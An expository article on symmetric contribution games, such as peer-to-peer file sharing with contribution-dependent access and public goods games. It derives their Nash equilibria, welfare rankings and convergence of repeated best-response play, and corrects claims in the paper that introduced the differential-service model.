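# Symmetric contribution games in which benefit rises with contribution: their Nash equilibria, and which one repeated play reaches

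## The game and its terms

A symmetric contribution game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Several identical players each decide how much to contribute. Each bears the burden of its own contribution and draws a benefit that grows with both its own contribution and the others'. People who share files over the internet play such a game if the software gives better service to those who share more. So do neighbours with a common tool shed, if those who lend more may borrow more. The same group, with the same burdens and tastes, can settle into a state where nobody contributes and nobody has a reason to start, or one where everybody contributes a good deal and each does well to continue.

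The running example comes from file sharing. Early peer-to-peer networks, in which users download directly from one another's machines, let people download files without sharing any. Buragohain, Agrawal and Suri, in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Incentives in P2P Systems* (2003), cite a measurement of the Gnutella network in which 25% of users shared no files. They proposed making each user's access depend on that user's contribution. KaZaA, another early network, already had a rough version of this. It scored users by the ratio of their uploads to their downloads, and when several people wanted the same file, those with low scores went to the back of the queue.

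### Four people sharing files

Suppose four people share files. Each chooses an amount d of disk space to contribute, in units that cost 1 apiece. A unit from somebody else is worth 1.5 to a person with full access to it. But access depends on contribution: a person who contributes d can reach only the fraction d/(1+d) of what the others offer. Contributing nothing opens nothing, one unit opens half, two units open two-thirds, and no amount opens quite everything. (This is the differential-service game of Buragohain and colleagues with small numbers put in.)

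If the other three contribute two units each, they offer six units between them, worth 9 at full access. The fourth person then faces these choices:

| Own contribution | Share of others' files within reach | Gross benefit | Cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 4.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 6.75 | 3 | 3.75 |
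| 5 | 5/6 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8/9 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

When people describe these games as ones in which benefit rises with contribution, they mean gross benefit, which rises all the way down the table. Net payoff, which is gross benefit minus cost, peaks at two units and is back to zero by eight, because each further unit costs as much as the last but adds less benefit. Rising gross benefit therefore does not imply that everyone should give as much as possible.

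### When everyone shares equally in the benefit

In the linear public goods game, the standard model of voluntary giving, the experimenter multiplies all contributions by some factor M and divides the result equally among the N members of the group, whatever each of them gave (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*). Every unit contributed therefore returns M/N to each member, including the giver. Economists call M/N the marginal per capita return. If it is below 1, the giver loses on every unit contributed, and if M is above 1, the group as a whole gains.

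Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used groups of four, gave each player 20 tokens a round, and set the return at 0.4. A player who contributes g tokens earns

20 − g + 0.4 × (total contributed by all four).

If all four keep everything, each earns 20. If all four give everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each earns 32. But a player who keeps all 20 while the other three give all of theirs earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44. Each token given returns 0.4 to the giver, a loss of 0.6, whatever the others do. Contributing zero therefore always earns a player the most, which makes it the dominant choice. But each token given returns 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 to the group, so the total is highest when everyone gives everything.

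That prediction assumes players care only about their own earnings, and people often depart from it. Alsobay and colleagues ran public goods games under 360 sets of conditions with 7,100 participants. In the first and larger wave, people in games without punishment contributed 73% of their endowment on average. Some of those games let players chat or reward one another, which may explain part of that figure. In Fehr and Gächter's simpler design, without punishment, between 53% and 75% of players contributed nothing in the tenth and final round.

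A variant of the token game ties access to contribution. Each player still gets back 0.4 per token it gives, but receives its return from the others' tokens only in proportion to its own contribution. A player who gives 10 of its 20 tokens gets half of that return, and a player who gives nothing gets none. If the other three players again give all their tokens, their contributions return 24 to a player with full access. For each token it gives, the fourth player still gives up 1 and gets back 0.4 directly, but it also receives another twentieth of the 24, which is 1.2. It therefore gains 0.6 per token given, instead of losing 0.6 as it did under the old rule. If it keeps everything, it now earns 20 instead of 44, and if it gives everything, it earns 32 as before.

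The new rule does not make giving dominant, however. If the other three give 5 tokens each, the return from their tokens is worth only 6, a twentieth of that is 0.3, and the player loses 0.3 on every token it gives. With these numbers, a player gains by giving only if the others give more than 10 tokens each on average. Unlike in the linear game, its best choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to give.

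### Best responses and equilibria

A player's best response is the contribution that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others contribute. In the file-sharing table, the best response is 2 when the three other players contribute 2 each. It rises to about 3.7 when they contribute 5 each and falls to 0 when they contribute nothing, because access to an empty pool is worth nothing.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of contributions, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) introduced the idea for players who act without communicating or forming coalitions. Four file sharers who contribute 2 units each are in equilibrium, because any one of them who alone contributes more or less ends with less than 4. They are also in equilibrium if they all contribute nothing, or if they all contribute half a unit, since half a unit is the best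 response to three others who contribute the same. In the linear game, zero is the only equilibrium, because no equilibrium can include a choice that some other choice always beats.

The definition covers only moves by one player at a time. It does not specify how the players reach an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) point out in *Learning and Equilibrium* that when a game has several equilibria, the concept rests on the assumption that all players expect the same one. Rational players need not share that expectation, even if each knows that the others are rational.

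A game is symmetric if the players are interchangeable. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) defines symmetry in public goods games as equal endowments, equally productive contributions and equal rewards. A symmetric equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which all players contribute the same amount. Symmetric games can also have equilibria in which players contribute different amounts. In one of the paper's games, two players hold 24 coins each, and each receives a reward of 20 if they contribute at least 24 coins in total. Contributing 12 each is an equilibrium, and so is 8 from one player and 16 from the other, since even the player who gives 16 ends with 28 and would end with only 24 by giving nothing.

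At least one symmetric equilibrium exists under mild conditions. Nash proved this for every symmetric game with finitely many players and choices, provided that players may choose at random among their options. *Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games* (Cheng, Reeves and colleagues, 2004) gives a version for choices that, like contributions, can take any value in a range. A symmetric equilibrium exists without randomising if the range includes both a lower and an upper limit, payoffs change smoothly enough, and a player's payoff never falls and then rises again as that player contributes more. The file-sharing example meets these conditions once contributions have a maximum. But the theorem does not show that the four sharers have an equilibrium with positive contributions, because the equilibrium at zero already satisfies it.

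### Spillovers, complements and welfare

Two properties of the payoffs do most of the work in games of this type. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, defined both while studying how an economy can get stuck at a low level of activity. Write V(x, d) for the payoff of a player who contributes x while every other player contributes d. In the file-sharing example, where three others give d each and every unit is worth 1.5,

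V(x, d) = 4.5d × x/(1+x) − x.

The game has positive spillovers if V rises with d: each player is better off when the others contribute more. The file sharers' game has them for anyone who contributes something. (A person who gives nothing reaches nothing, and so gains nothing from the others' generosity.)

Contributions are strategic complements if a player gains more from contributing a little more when the others contribute more. In calculus terms, the cross-derivative ∂²V/∂x∂d is positive. For example, going from one unit to two costs a file sharer 1 and opens another sixth of the others' files. If the others contribute half a unit each, that sixth is worth 0.375, which is less than the step costs. It is worth 1.5 if they contribute 2 each, and 3.75 if they contribute 5 each. Best responses therefore slope upward, meaning that a player's best contribution rises with the others' contributions.

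The linear public goods game has positive spillovers but no strategic complements. Each player benefits when others give, but a token returns 0.4 to its giver whether the others give everything or nothing, so their giving doesn't increase the player's incentive to give. Making access to the public good depend on a player's own contribution adds strategic complementarity.

Total welfare is the sum of all players' payoffs, net of the cost of contributing. In the file-sharing example, it is 16 at the equilibrium where each player contributes two units, 1 when each contributes half a unit, and 0 when nobody contributes. Economists call equilibria Pareto-ranked if, for any two of them, every player is better off in the same one. In general, a larger total does not mean that every player is better off, since some players' gains can outweigh others' losses. But in a symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric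 game, all players earn the same, so of two such equilibria, every player prefers the one with the larger total.

Cooper and John call it a coordination failure when a group is at one equilibrium while a better one exists. Everyone would gain if the whole group moved to the better equilibrium, but no one gains by moving alone. Even the best equilibrium need not be the best outcome. If the four sharers contributed three units each, every one of them would earn 7.125, compared with 4 at their best equilibrium, but each could then earn more by contributing a little less.

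### Two meanings of "repeated play"

If a single round can end in several ways, the next question is what happens when players repeat the game. "Repeated play" has two meanings here, and they can lead to opposite predictions.

In the first, players adjust short-sightedly. Each round, every player picks the contribution that gives it the highest payoff against what the others have been doing, without considering how its choice will affect what they do later. Fudenberg and Levine's 2009 review calls this strategic myopia and gives the usual defence: in a large population where strangers meet at random, a player will hardly ever face the same opponent twice, so it gains nothing by giving up payoff today to influence that opponent tomorrow. The defence is weaker when the same players keep meeting, as when four people share files every week.

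In the second, players weigh future payoffs as well as current ones when they choose. Game theorists usually keep the term "repeated game" for this case. A strategy is then a plan that covers every possible history, such as "contribute everything as long as everyone else has, and nothing after that." Suppose all four players in the linear token game follow this plan. A player who deviates by keeping its tokens earns 44 instead of 32 in that round, then 20 instead of 32 in every later round. Whether that is worth it depends on how much the player cares about later rounds. Short-sighted players in the same game contribute nothing from the start.

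Wang and colleagues note that the linear game has a single equilibrium when played once, with no contributions, but infinitely many when repeated infinitely. This is an instance of a general result known as the folk theorem. The additional equilibria disappear if players know which round is the last. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) explain in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* that such players have no reason to contribute in the final round, hence none in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

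Studies of file sharing have used both meanings. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Incentives in Content Production and Sharing* (2009) uses a repeated game in the full sense, in which users can refuse to upload to anyone who has ever broken the agreed pattern of sharing. Buragohain and colleagues write that the equilibrium with higher welfare will come about "in a repeated game setting", but they mean short-sighted adjustment. One user sets a contribution, a second chooses the best response to it, and they keep responding to each other in turn. Neither considers future rounds, and neither rewards or punishes the other.

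Even on that reading, the claim is stronger than their own analysis supports. In that analysis, users who start with very small contributions give up until nobody contributes anything, so the path affects the outcome. Fudenberg and Levine (2016), in *Whither Game Theory?*, say that most economists now think equilibrium results from learning, imitation or evolution, and that how a group gets there may give clues about which of several equilibria it will reach. For contribution games, the question is whether repeated play leads a group to the equilibrium that all its members prefer and, if it does so only sometimes, how the outcome depends on where they start, how they adjust and how far ahead they look.

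## Finding and ranking symmetric equilibria

Predicting which equilibrium a group will reach first requires a complete list of its equilibria. The symmetric ones can be found by studying a single player. If every other player contributes d, this player's best response is the contribution x that maximises V(x, d), and a symmetric equilibrium occurs where that x equals d. Hefti (2017), in *Equilibria in symmetric games*, uses this step to give a game with any number of players the structure of a two-player game.

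### Candidates and checks

Write V₁ for the rate at which a player's payoff changes as its own contribution x rises, and V₂ for the rate at which it changes as the others' common contribution d rises. If a best response lies strictly between the lowest and highest possible contributions, V₁ must be zero there, since otherwise the player would gain by giving slightly more or slightly less. A symmetric equilibrium inside the range therefore solves

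V₁(d, d) = 0.

To find a symmetric equilibrium, one differentiates with respect to x while holding d fixed, and only then sets x equal to d. Setting x = d first and then maximising gives the contribution that the group would choose jointly, which is usually different.

For the four file sharers, V(x, d) = 4.5d × x/(1+x) − x, so V₁(x, d) = 4.5d/(1+x)² − 1. Setting V₁ = 0 and x = d gives 4.5d = (1+d)², or d² − 2.5d + 1 = 0, whose solutions are 0.5 and 2.

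So far these are only candidates, because V₁ is also zero at a minimum of the payoff. The second-order condition rules out a minimum by requiring V₁₁, the rate at which V₁ changes as x rises, to be negative. Here V₁₁ = −9d/(1+x)³, which is negative at every x as long as the others contribute something. The payoff then has a single peak, so no other contribution does better, and both candidates are equilibria.

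Equilibria at the ends of the range need not solve the equation. A player at the lowest contribution can only move up, so V₁ may be negative there, and at the highest contribution it may be positive. In the file-sharing game, zero is an equilibrium but does not solve the equation, because V₁(0, 0) = −1. Buragohain and colleagues work from the equation and count "exactly two" Nash equilibria, which leaves out zero. The token game that ties access to contribution has three symmetric equilibria. Two are at the ends, where everyone gives nothing or everyone gives all 20 tokens. The third is at 10 tokens each, where a player breaks even on every token, so any other contribution would do just as well.

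A player may gain from a large change in contribution even when no small change helps. Buragohain and colleagues allow for steeper access rules of the form p(d) = d^α/(1+d^α), where a larger exponent α makes access rise more abruptly. The file sharers have α = 1. With α = 4, contributing half a unit gives access to only 1/17 of the others' files, one unit still gives access to half, and two units give access to 16/17. The second parameter is the scaled benefit B, which is the benefit per unit of the others' contribution, divided by the unit cost and multiplied by the number of other players. For the four sharers, B = 1.5 × 3 = 4.5.

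When α = 4 and B = 1.1, the first-order condition has two solutions, at about 0.86 and 1.17. The formula that Buragohain and colleagues give for general exponents produces both, but neither is an equilibrium. At 0.86 the second-order condition fails because the player's payoff is at a local minimum, so the player would gain by contributing either more or less. At 1.17 the payoff is at a local maximum, but it is −0.33, and a player who switches to contributing nothing gets 0. The only symmetric equilibrium left is the one where nobody contributes.

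### The best-response curve

A graph can show a player's best response (vertical axis) to each common contribution by the others (horizontal axis). The symmetric equilibria are the points where this curve meets the 45-degree line, on which the player's contribution equals the others'.

For the file sharers, the best response is √(4.5d) − 1, or zero where that expression is negative. It stays at zero until the others contribute about 0.22 each, because below that level even a small contribution would lower a sharer's payoff. The curve then rises steeply, crosses the 45-degree line from below at 0.5, crosses back from above at 2, and stays below it after that. Its slope is 1.5 at the first crossing and 0.75 at the second.

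The slope of the curve is −V₁₂/V₁₁. Since V₁₁ is negative at a peak, the curve slopes upward exactly where the cross-derivative V₁₂ is positive, that is, where contributions are strategic complements.

Cooper and John derive their results from this picture. They assume that payoffs are smooth and concave in a player's own contribution, so each player has a single best response that varies continuously. They also assume that V₁(d, d) is positive near zero and negative near the upper limit. The curve therefore starts above the line and ends below it, so it must cross the line in between. Unlike their games, the file-sharing game has an equilibrium at zero, because it violates the assumption about V₁ there.

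Their first proposition is that more than one symmetric equilibrium can exist only if contributions are strategic complements over some range. If the best-response curve meets the 45-degree line at two points, its average slope between them is 1. Its slope must therefore be at least 1 somewhere between those points, and a positive slope means that contributions are strategic complements there.

Neither complements nor a steep curve guarantees several equilibria. Suppose a unit from somebody else is worth 1 to the file sharers instead of 1.5. The equation becomes 3d = (1+d)², which has no real solution. The curve still starts rising at d = 1/3 with a slope of 1.5, but it flattens before it reaches the line, so zero is the only equilibrium. A slope above 1 at an equilibrium does guarantee several. The curve crosses the line from below there, so under Cooper and John's assumptions it must also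 cross once further left and once further right.

Hefti shows that the number of symmetric equilibria is odd if none lies at an end of the range and the curve never touches the line without crossing it. Under these conditions, there is exactly one equilibrium if and only if every crossing is from above. An even number of solutions therefore means that a condition fails or an equilibrium has been missed. The file sharers' equation, for example, has two solutions and misses the equilibrium at zero.

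### Why equilibria are too low, and which is best

Cooper and John's second proposition is that spillovers make every interior equilibrium inefficient. If all players change their contributions together, each one's payoff changes at the rate V₁ + V₂. At an interior equilibrium V₁ is zero, so the rate is V₂. Unless V₂ is also zero, either a small joint increase or a small joint decrease benefits everyone. For the file sharers at two units each, V₂ is 3, so if all four add a tenth of a unit, each gains about 0.3.

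With positive spillovers, the group gains when everyone contributes more than at an equilibrium. Cooper and John's third proposition follows from this: if the group could choose jointly, it would choose a contribution above every equilibrium. They place that contribution inside the range by assuming that the joint payoff eventually falls. In the file-sharing game, the joint payoff keeps rising once contributions are large, because another unit from everybody brings each person almost 4.5 and costs each person 1. The group would therefore do best at the maximum their disks allow.

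Neither result covers equilibria at the ends of the range. When all four sharers move from zero to a very small contribution, each loses, because they get back only a tiny share of a tiny pool. They gain only if everyone gives more than 2/7 of a unit. A group at zero therefore can't leave it through small joint increases that each make its members better off. At the other end, the equilibrium in which everyone in the tied-access token game gives all 20 tokens is also the best outcome for the group, since nobody has more to give.

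The fourth proposition is that, with positive spillovers, everyone is at least as well off in a higher equilibrium as in a lower one. Cooper and John prove it with calculus, by following a player's payoff along the best-response curve, but it can also be proved without calculus. If everyone contributes L at a low symmetric equilibrium and H at a high one, a player in a group at H could contribute L instead and earn V(L, H). This is at least V(L, L), because the others' extra contributions can't lower the player's payoff. But H is the player's best response, so V(H, H) is at least V(L, H), and therefore at least V(L, L). For the file sharers, V(H, H) is 4, V(L, H) is 2.5 (for someone who gives half a unit while the others give two), and V(L, L) is 0.25.

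This proof assumes neither complementarity nor smoothness, and it covers equilibria at the ends of the contribution range. It allows ties in payoff. In the token game, a player who gives nothing gains nothing from the others' contributions, and everyone earns 20 tokens whether all give 10 or all give none.

Complementarity also magnifies the effect of changes in the payoffs. If a unit of somebody else's files rises in value from 1.5 to 1.6, a sharer whose companions stay at 2 would raise its own contribution to 2.10. But the others have the same reason to give more, and each increase justifies a further one, so the high equilibrium moves to 2.38. Cooper and John call this a multiplier. For small changes it equals 1/(1 − slope), which is 4 at the high equilibrium, where the slope is 0.75. The low equilibrium instead falls from 0.5 to 0.42.

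### The largest and smallest equilibria

The calculus finds symmetric equilibria but leaves open whether there are others. Work on supermodular games answers that question using only which contributions are larger and which are smaller. If each player chooses one number from a closed range and payoffs are continuous, a game is supermodular when a player's gain from moving from any contribution to any higher one never shrinks as another player gives more. This condition expresses strategic complementarity without derivatives. If players choose several quantities at once, such as disk space and bandwidth, a player's gain from raising one must also never shrink when they raise another. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) notes that this second condition holds trivially when each player chooses a single number. In a supermodular game, payoffs may have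 dips and several peaks, and best responses may jump.

One set of contributions is higher than another if no player gives less in it and at least one gives more. Donald Topkis proved in 1979 that such games have an equilibrium above all the others and one below all the others, and gave a procedure for computing both. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, weaken his conditions slightly and extend the result beyond Nash equilibrium. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, report that the whole set of equilibria is a complete lattice, meaning that for any collection of equilibria, there is a lowest equilibrium at or above all of them and a highest at or below all of them.

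The procedure starts all players at the maximum contribution and has them repeatedly switch to their best responses. A player with several best responses chooses the largest. The table shows the procedure for two versions of the file-sharing game, in which each player can contribute at most 10 units.

| Step | α = 1, B = 4.5 | α = 4, B = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5.71 | 2.09 |
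| 2 | 4.07 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 3.28 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.58 | 0 |
| Limit | 2 | 0 |

The first step cannot go up, because 10 is the maximum. After that, each player faces contributions no higher than before, so under complementarity its best response cannot rise. Contributions therefore never increase, and since they cannot fall below zero, they converge to a limit. The limit is an equilibrium, because if some other contribution did strictly better there, by continuity it would also have done better late in the sequence.

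It is also the largest equilibrium. No equilibrium lies above the starting point. If an equilibrium lies at or below one step of the sequence, the players' best responses to it lie at or below the next step, and those best responses are the equilibrium itself. So the sequence never drops below any equilibrium.

The second column can also be used to check for large deviations if the calculation compares every possible contribution at every step. When each of the other players contributes 1.43 units, no positive contribution gives a player a higher payoff than contributing nothing, so the best response jumps to zero.

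Similarly, starting everyone at zero and repeatedly taking the smallest best responses gives the smallest equilibrium. In both versions of the game this is zero, so the sequence stays where it starts. Under the steep rule, the largest equilibrium is also zero, so there is no other equilibrium of any kind. In the original game, the largest equilibrium is 2, and neither sequence reaches the equilibrium at 0.5.

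*On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices* (Olszewski, 2021) shows that starting in the middle need not lead to an equilibrium. In one of the paper's games, each of two players does best by matching the other's contribution. If they start at different contributions and move at the same time, they swap contributions forever.

Finding equilibria in the middle requires other methods. Solving the file sharers' quadratic is a simple case of the method in *Finding all pure-strategy equilibria in games with continuous strategies* (Judd, Renner and Schmedders, 2012), which writes the equilibrium conditions as polynomial equations and computes every solution. *Finding all equilibria in games of strategic complements* (Echenique, 2007) gives a fast algorithm for finding all equilibria in which players do not randomise. It applies to finite games, so contributions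 would have to come in steps, such as whole gigabytes.

The falling sequence also shows which contributions can be ruled out by reasoning alone, which is the central subject of Milgrom and Roberts's paper. If nobody can give more than 10 units, no file sharer should give more than 5.71, whatever it expects from the others. If all of them realise this, none should give more than 4.07, then 3.28, and so on down to 2. File sharers can therefore rule out everything above the largest equilibrium without a shared expectation about which equilibrium to play, but in this game they can rule out nothing between 0 and 2. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that the bounds can be too wide to help, and that the lowest and highest possible choices may themselves be equilibria. They prove that the same bounds hold in the long run for many kinds of learning.

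### Why the players give the same amount

In a symmetric supermodular game, the largest and smallest equilibria are symmetric, because identical players who start the procedure at the same point make the same move at every step. If the game has only one symmetric equilibrium, the largest and smallest equilibria are the same, so there is no asymmetric equilibrium.

Contributions are strict complements if the gain from contributing more strictly rises when another player gives more. If each player also chooses a single number, every equilibrium without randomising is symmetric, as Vives and Vravosinos state. Suppose instead that Ann gives more than Bob in some equilibrium. They face the same contributions from everyone else, but Bob also faces Ann's larger contribution, while Ann faces Bob's smaller one. Bob therefore has the stronger incentive to give, so his best response cannot be below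 hers, which contradicts the assumption. The file sharers' only equilibria are therefore 0, 0.5 and 2, apart from any in which they randomise.

The word "strict" matters because, in the linear public goods game with a marginal per capita return of exactly 1, each token a player contributes returns exactly one token to that player. Every combination of contributions is therefore an equilibrium, including very unequal ones.

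Amir, Jakubczyk and Knauff (2008), in *Symmetric versus asymmetric equilibria in symmetric supermodular games*, find that when players choose several things at once rather than a single number, asymmetric equilibria can exist even under strict complements. If spillovers have the same sign throughout, some symmetric equilibrium is still better for everyone than all the asymmetric ones, but this does not hold in general.

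Echenique (2000), in *Mixed Equilibria in Games of Strategic Complementarities*, shows that when choices are one-dimensional, allowing players to randomise does not change the largest and smallest equilibria. Any equilibrium that involves randomising lies between these two.

The welfare ranking extends to all equilibria, symmetric or not, and Milgrom and Roberts need to check only how the others' contributions affect a player who contributes the minimum. In file sharing, the others' contributions neither help nor harm a player who gives nothing. Under complementarity, the gain from giving something instead of nothing never shrinks as the others give more, so larger contributions by the others cannot harm a player who contributes. The largest equilibrium is therefore best for every player and the smallest is worst.

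Milgrom and Roberts apply this to a model in which traders search for partners. Each trader's chance of a match is proportional to their own effort times the total effort of the others. Zero effort by everyone is an equilibrium here too. If the cost of effort is smooth and convex, every common effort level at which the marginal benefit of searching equals its marginal cost is also an equilibrium, and all traders prefer the equilibria with higher effort.

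### Negative spillovers and partial complementarity

If the others' contributions harm a player, the ranking reverses. Cooper and John note that players then prefer the lower equilibria, and that even the lowest interior one is too high. The arms race in Milgrom and Roberts's paper is an example if a lead in weapons is valuable. Each country pays for its weapons and benefits from the difference between its stock and its rival's. The benefit flattens as the lead grows, so a country gains more from another weapon when it is further behind, which makes the two stocks complements. In a symmetric equilibrium the difference is zero, so neither country gains an advantage from its weapons, and both would be better off with smaller arsenals of equal size.

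Spillovers can also help some players and harm others, in which case the largest equilibrium is best for the players they help and worst for those they harm. For example, when manufacturers choose whether to adopt a new technology, those the old one served badly prefer the equilibrium with the most adoption, and those it served well prefer the one with the least. If spillovers are positive at some contribution levels and negative at others, size alone is not enough to rank the equilibria.

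Partial complementarity causes a different problem. Suppose best responses rise at first and then fall, because people stop adding to a pool that is already large. Solving V₁(d, d) = 0 and running the checks still works, and positive spillovers still rank the symmetric equilibria. But the procedure that starts from the top becomes unreliable, because the best response to the maximum may be very low and the first step can then jump below the equilibrium being sought.

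Equilibria no longer have to be symmetric either. In the threshold game where two players need 24 coins between them, 8 and 16 form an equilibrium because a larger contribution from one leaves less for the other to supply. Hefti gives a condition that rules out such equilibria without requiring complements. If two players give different amounts a and b in an equilibrium, they could also swap contributions because they are identical. With the other players' contributions fixed, the best-response curve therefore passes through both (a, b) and (b, a). The line between those points has a slope of −1, so a smooth curve through them must have that slope somewhere between them. Asymmetric equilibria are therefore impossible if the slope of a player's best response to one other player's contribution is always above −1. Contests for a prize can meet this condition even though a contestant's best effort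 may rise and then fall as rivals try harder.

When each player chooses one number, a symmetric equilibrium exists if the best-response curve never jumps downward. Vives and Vravosinos trace the argument for this through decades of economics. Because contributions stay within their range, the curve starts on or above the 45-degree line and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line unless it jumps downward across it. Garcia, Amir and Knauff (2010), in *Symmetry-Breaking in Two-player Games via Strategic Substitutes and Diagonal Nonconcavity*, construct symmetric two-player games whose only equilibria without randomising are asymmetric.

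Contributions are strategic substitutes if each player wants to give less when others give more. Games of this kind may have no equilibrium unless players randomise. *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* points out that the fixed-point theorem behind the results on strategic complements has no counterpart when best responses fall as others give more. An equilibrium without randomising does exist if each player chooses from an interval and the others' contributions affect that player's payoff only through their sum.

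With two players, Xavier Vives's trick of reversing the order of one player's contributions, so that giving less counts as a higher choice, also turns substitutes into complements. The theorems then apply, but the "largest" equilibrium is the one where one player gives the most and the other the least. With positive spillovers, it is the best equilibrium for the player who gives least and the worst for the one who gives most. The trick does not work in general with three or more players.

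Some games that are not supermodular still have all the useful properties of supermodular games. Best responses depend only on how a player ranks its options, so any transformation of payoffs that preserves the ranking leaves the equilibria unchanged. Milgrom and Roberts take logarithms of payoffs to extend the theory to several models of price competition. Yu (2024), in *Nash equilibria of games with generalized complementarities*, weakens the conditions on the ranking itself and proves that the equilibria still form a non-empty complete lattice.

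## Exact solution when access depends on contribution

The differential-service game is simple enough to have exact formulas for every equilibrium and payoff. These formulas also correct several claims in the paper that introduced the game.

### The payoff

In the model of Buragohain and colleagues, a user contributes an amount D, for example disk space over a week, at a fixed cost per unit. The network's designer picks a reference amount D₀, such as 20 MB a week, and measures each contribution as d = D/D₀. When a user who contributes d requests a file, the other user accepts with probability p(d), so over many requests the requester obtains that fraction of what the others offer.

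If payoffs are counted in units of the cost of contributing D₀, user i earns

u_i = −d_i + p(d_i) × b × S, with p(d) = d^α/(1 + d^α),

where S is the sum of the others' contributions and b is what a unit of somebody else's contribution is worth, divided by what a unit costs. The product bS is therefore the value of everything the others offer, measured in the same units as the player's own cost. For the four file sharers b is 1.5.

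### Best responses and equilibria when α = 1

With α = 1, access is d/(1+d), and the payoff changes with the player's own contribution at the rate

bS/(1+d)² − 1.

This rate falls as d rises. If bS is 1 or less, the rate is negative at every positive d and the player should give nothing. Otherwise the payoff peaks where (1+d)² = bS. The best response is therefore

max(0, √(bS) − 1).

Substituting (1+d)² for bS in the payoff gives −d + (1+d)² × d/(1+d), which simplifies to d². A player who responds optimally therefore earns the square of its contribution, whether or not the group is in equilibrium. For example, if the other three sharers give 5 units each, bS is 22.5, the best response is 3.74 and the payoff is 14.

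In a symmetric equilibrium everyone gives the same d, so S = (N−1)d. With the scaled benefit B = b(N−1), bS becomes Bd, and the condition (1+d)² = Bd rearranges to

d² − (B − 2)d + 1 = 0,

with the two solutions

d = [B − 2 ± √(B(B − 4))]/2.

Real solutions exist only if B is at least 4. At B = 4, both solutions equal 1. Above 4 they differ, and because their product is always 1, the low equilibrium is the reciprocal of the high one. For the four sharers, B is 4.5 and the solutions are 0.5 and 2. Squaring them gives payoffs of 0.25 and 4 per player.

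Since B grows with the number of players, group size alone can determine whether sharing sustains itself. In the table, b stays at 1.5 and only the number of sharers changes.

| Sharers | B | Low equilibrium | Payoff there | High equilibrium | Payoff there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | none | – | none | – |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 3.73 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 5.31 | 28.2 |
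| 11 | 15 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 12.92 | 167.0 |

A group of three has no equilibrium in which people share, but a group of four does. Payoffs then rise steeply as the group grows, partly because every newcomer's files are as valuable in the model as everyone else's. In a real network, newcomers would bring more and more duplicates, so b would fall as the group grew and B would rise more slowly than in the table.

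The formula also describes what happens as a large network shrinks. If B starts at 12, about two-thirds of the users can leave before it drops to 4, which is also the limit that Buragohain and colleagues found in simulations. At B = 4 everyone still gives 1 unit and earns 1, but just below it no positive equilibrium exists. Near this limit, small changes in B have large effects. Raising B by 0.25%, from 4 to 4.01, raises the high equilibrium from 1 to about 1.1.

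### The equilibrium at zero

Zero is an equilibrium at every value of α and B, because a player who contributes d when nobody else contributes earns −d. When α = 1, there are three symmetric equilibria if B is above 4, two (zero and 1) if B is 4, and only zero if B is below 4.

In the slides for their conference talk, Buragohain and colleagues leave zero out of the count of equilibria for B above 4 and state that there is no equilibrium for B below 4. The second claim can't be right, because with α = 1 and a maximum contribution, the theorem by Cheng and colleagues guarantees a symmetric equilibrium for every B. The error comes from writing the best response as √(bS) − 1 without the floor at zero. When S is 0, that formula gives −1, which is not a possible contribution, so solving it doesn't produce the equilibrium at zero.

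Tsai (2019), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of P2P File-Sharing Systems*, studies the same model and does include the equilibrium at zero, calling the others "non-collapsing". For two players and a broad class of access rules with diminishing returns, Tsai proves that zero is always an equilibrium and that play returns to it after small disturbances. With α = 1, if everybody gives a small amount d, each gets back only about Bd².

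### What the critical value measures

At B = 4, each player earns 1 in the positive equilibrium and would earn 0 by staying out, so no player is indifferent between the two. Buragohain and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that a user at exactly 4 is indifferent. They are also wrong to interpret 4 as the benefit below which a user is better off staying out.

When B is below 4, a user may still gain by joining. For example, if two of the three sharers with B = 3 give 1 unit each, bS is 3, and the third does best by giving 0.73, which earns 0.54. A user gains by joining if bS exceeds 1, which depends on how much the others are giving as well as how much they could be worth.

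The group as a whole can gain from sharing at much lower values of B. If everybody gives d, each earns

d × (Bd/(1+d) − 1),

which is positive once d exceeds 1/(B−1). For the three sharers that means anything above half a unit, and at 2 units each they would all earn 2. Only when B is 1 or less, as Tsai notes, does no common contribution beat zero.

So for B between 1 and 4, sharing is worthwhile but doesn't sustain itself. If the three sharers agreed on 2 units each, each would do best by cutting to 1.45. Once all had done so, the best response would fall to 1.09, then to 0.80, and after three more rounds to zero. Such cuts can stop at a positive level only when B reaches 4.

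### No equilibrium has unequal contributions

The general argument from strict complements already excludes equilibria in which identical players give different amounts. In this game there is also a direct proof. Let T be the total contribution of all players, including the one under study. A player who gives a positive amount d faces S = T − d, so its best response satisfies

(1+d)² = b(T − d).

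The left side rises with d and the right side falls, so for a given T only one d satisfies the equation. All players who contribute therefore contribute the same amount.

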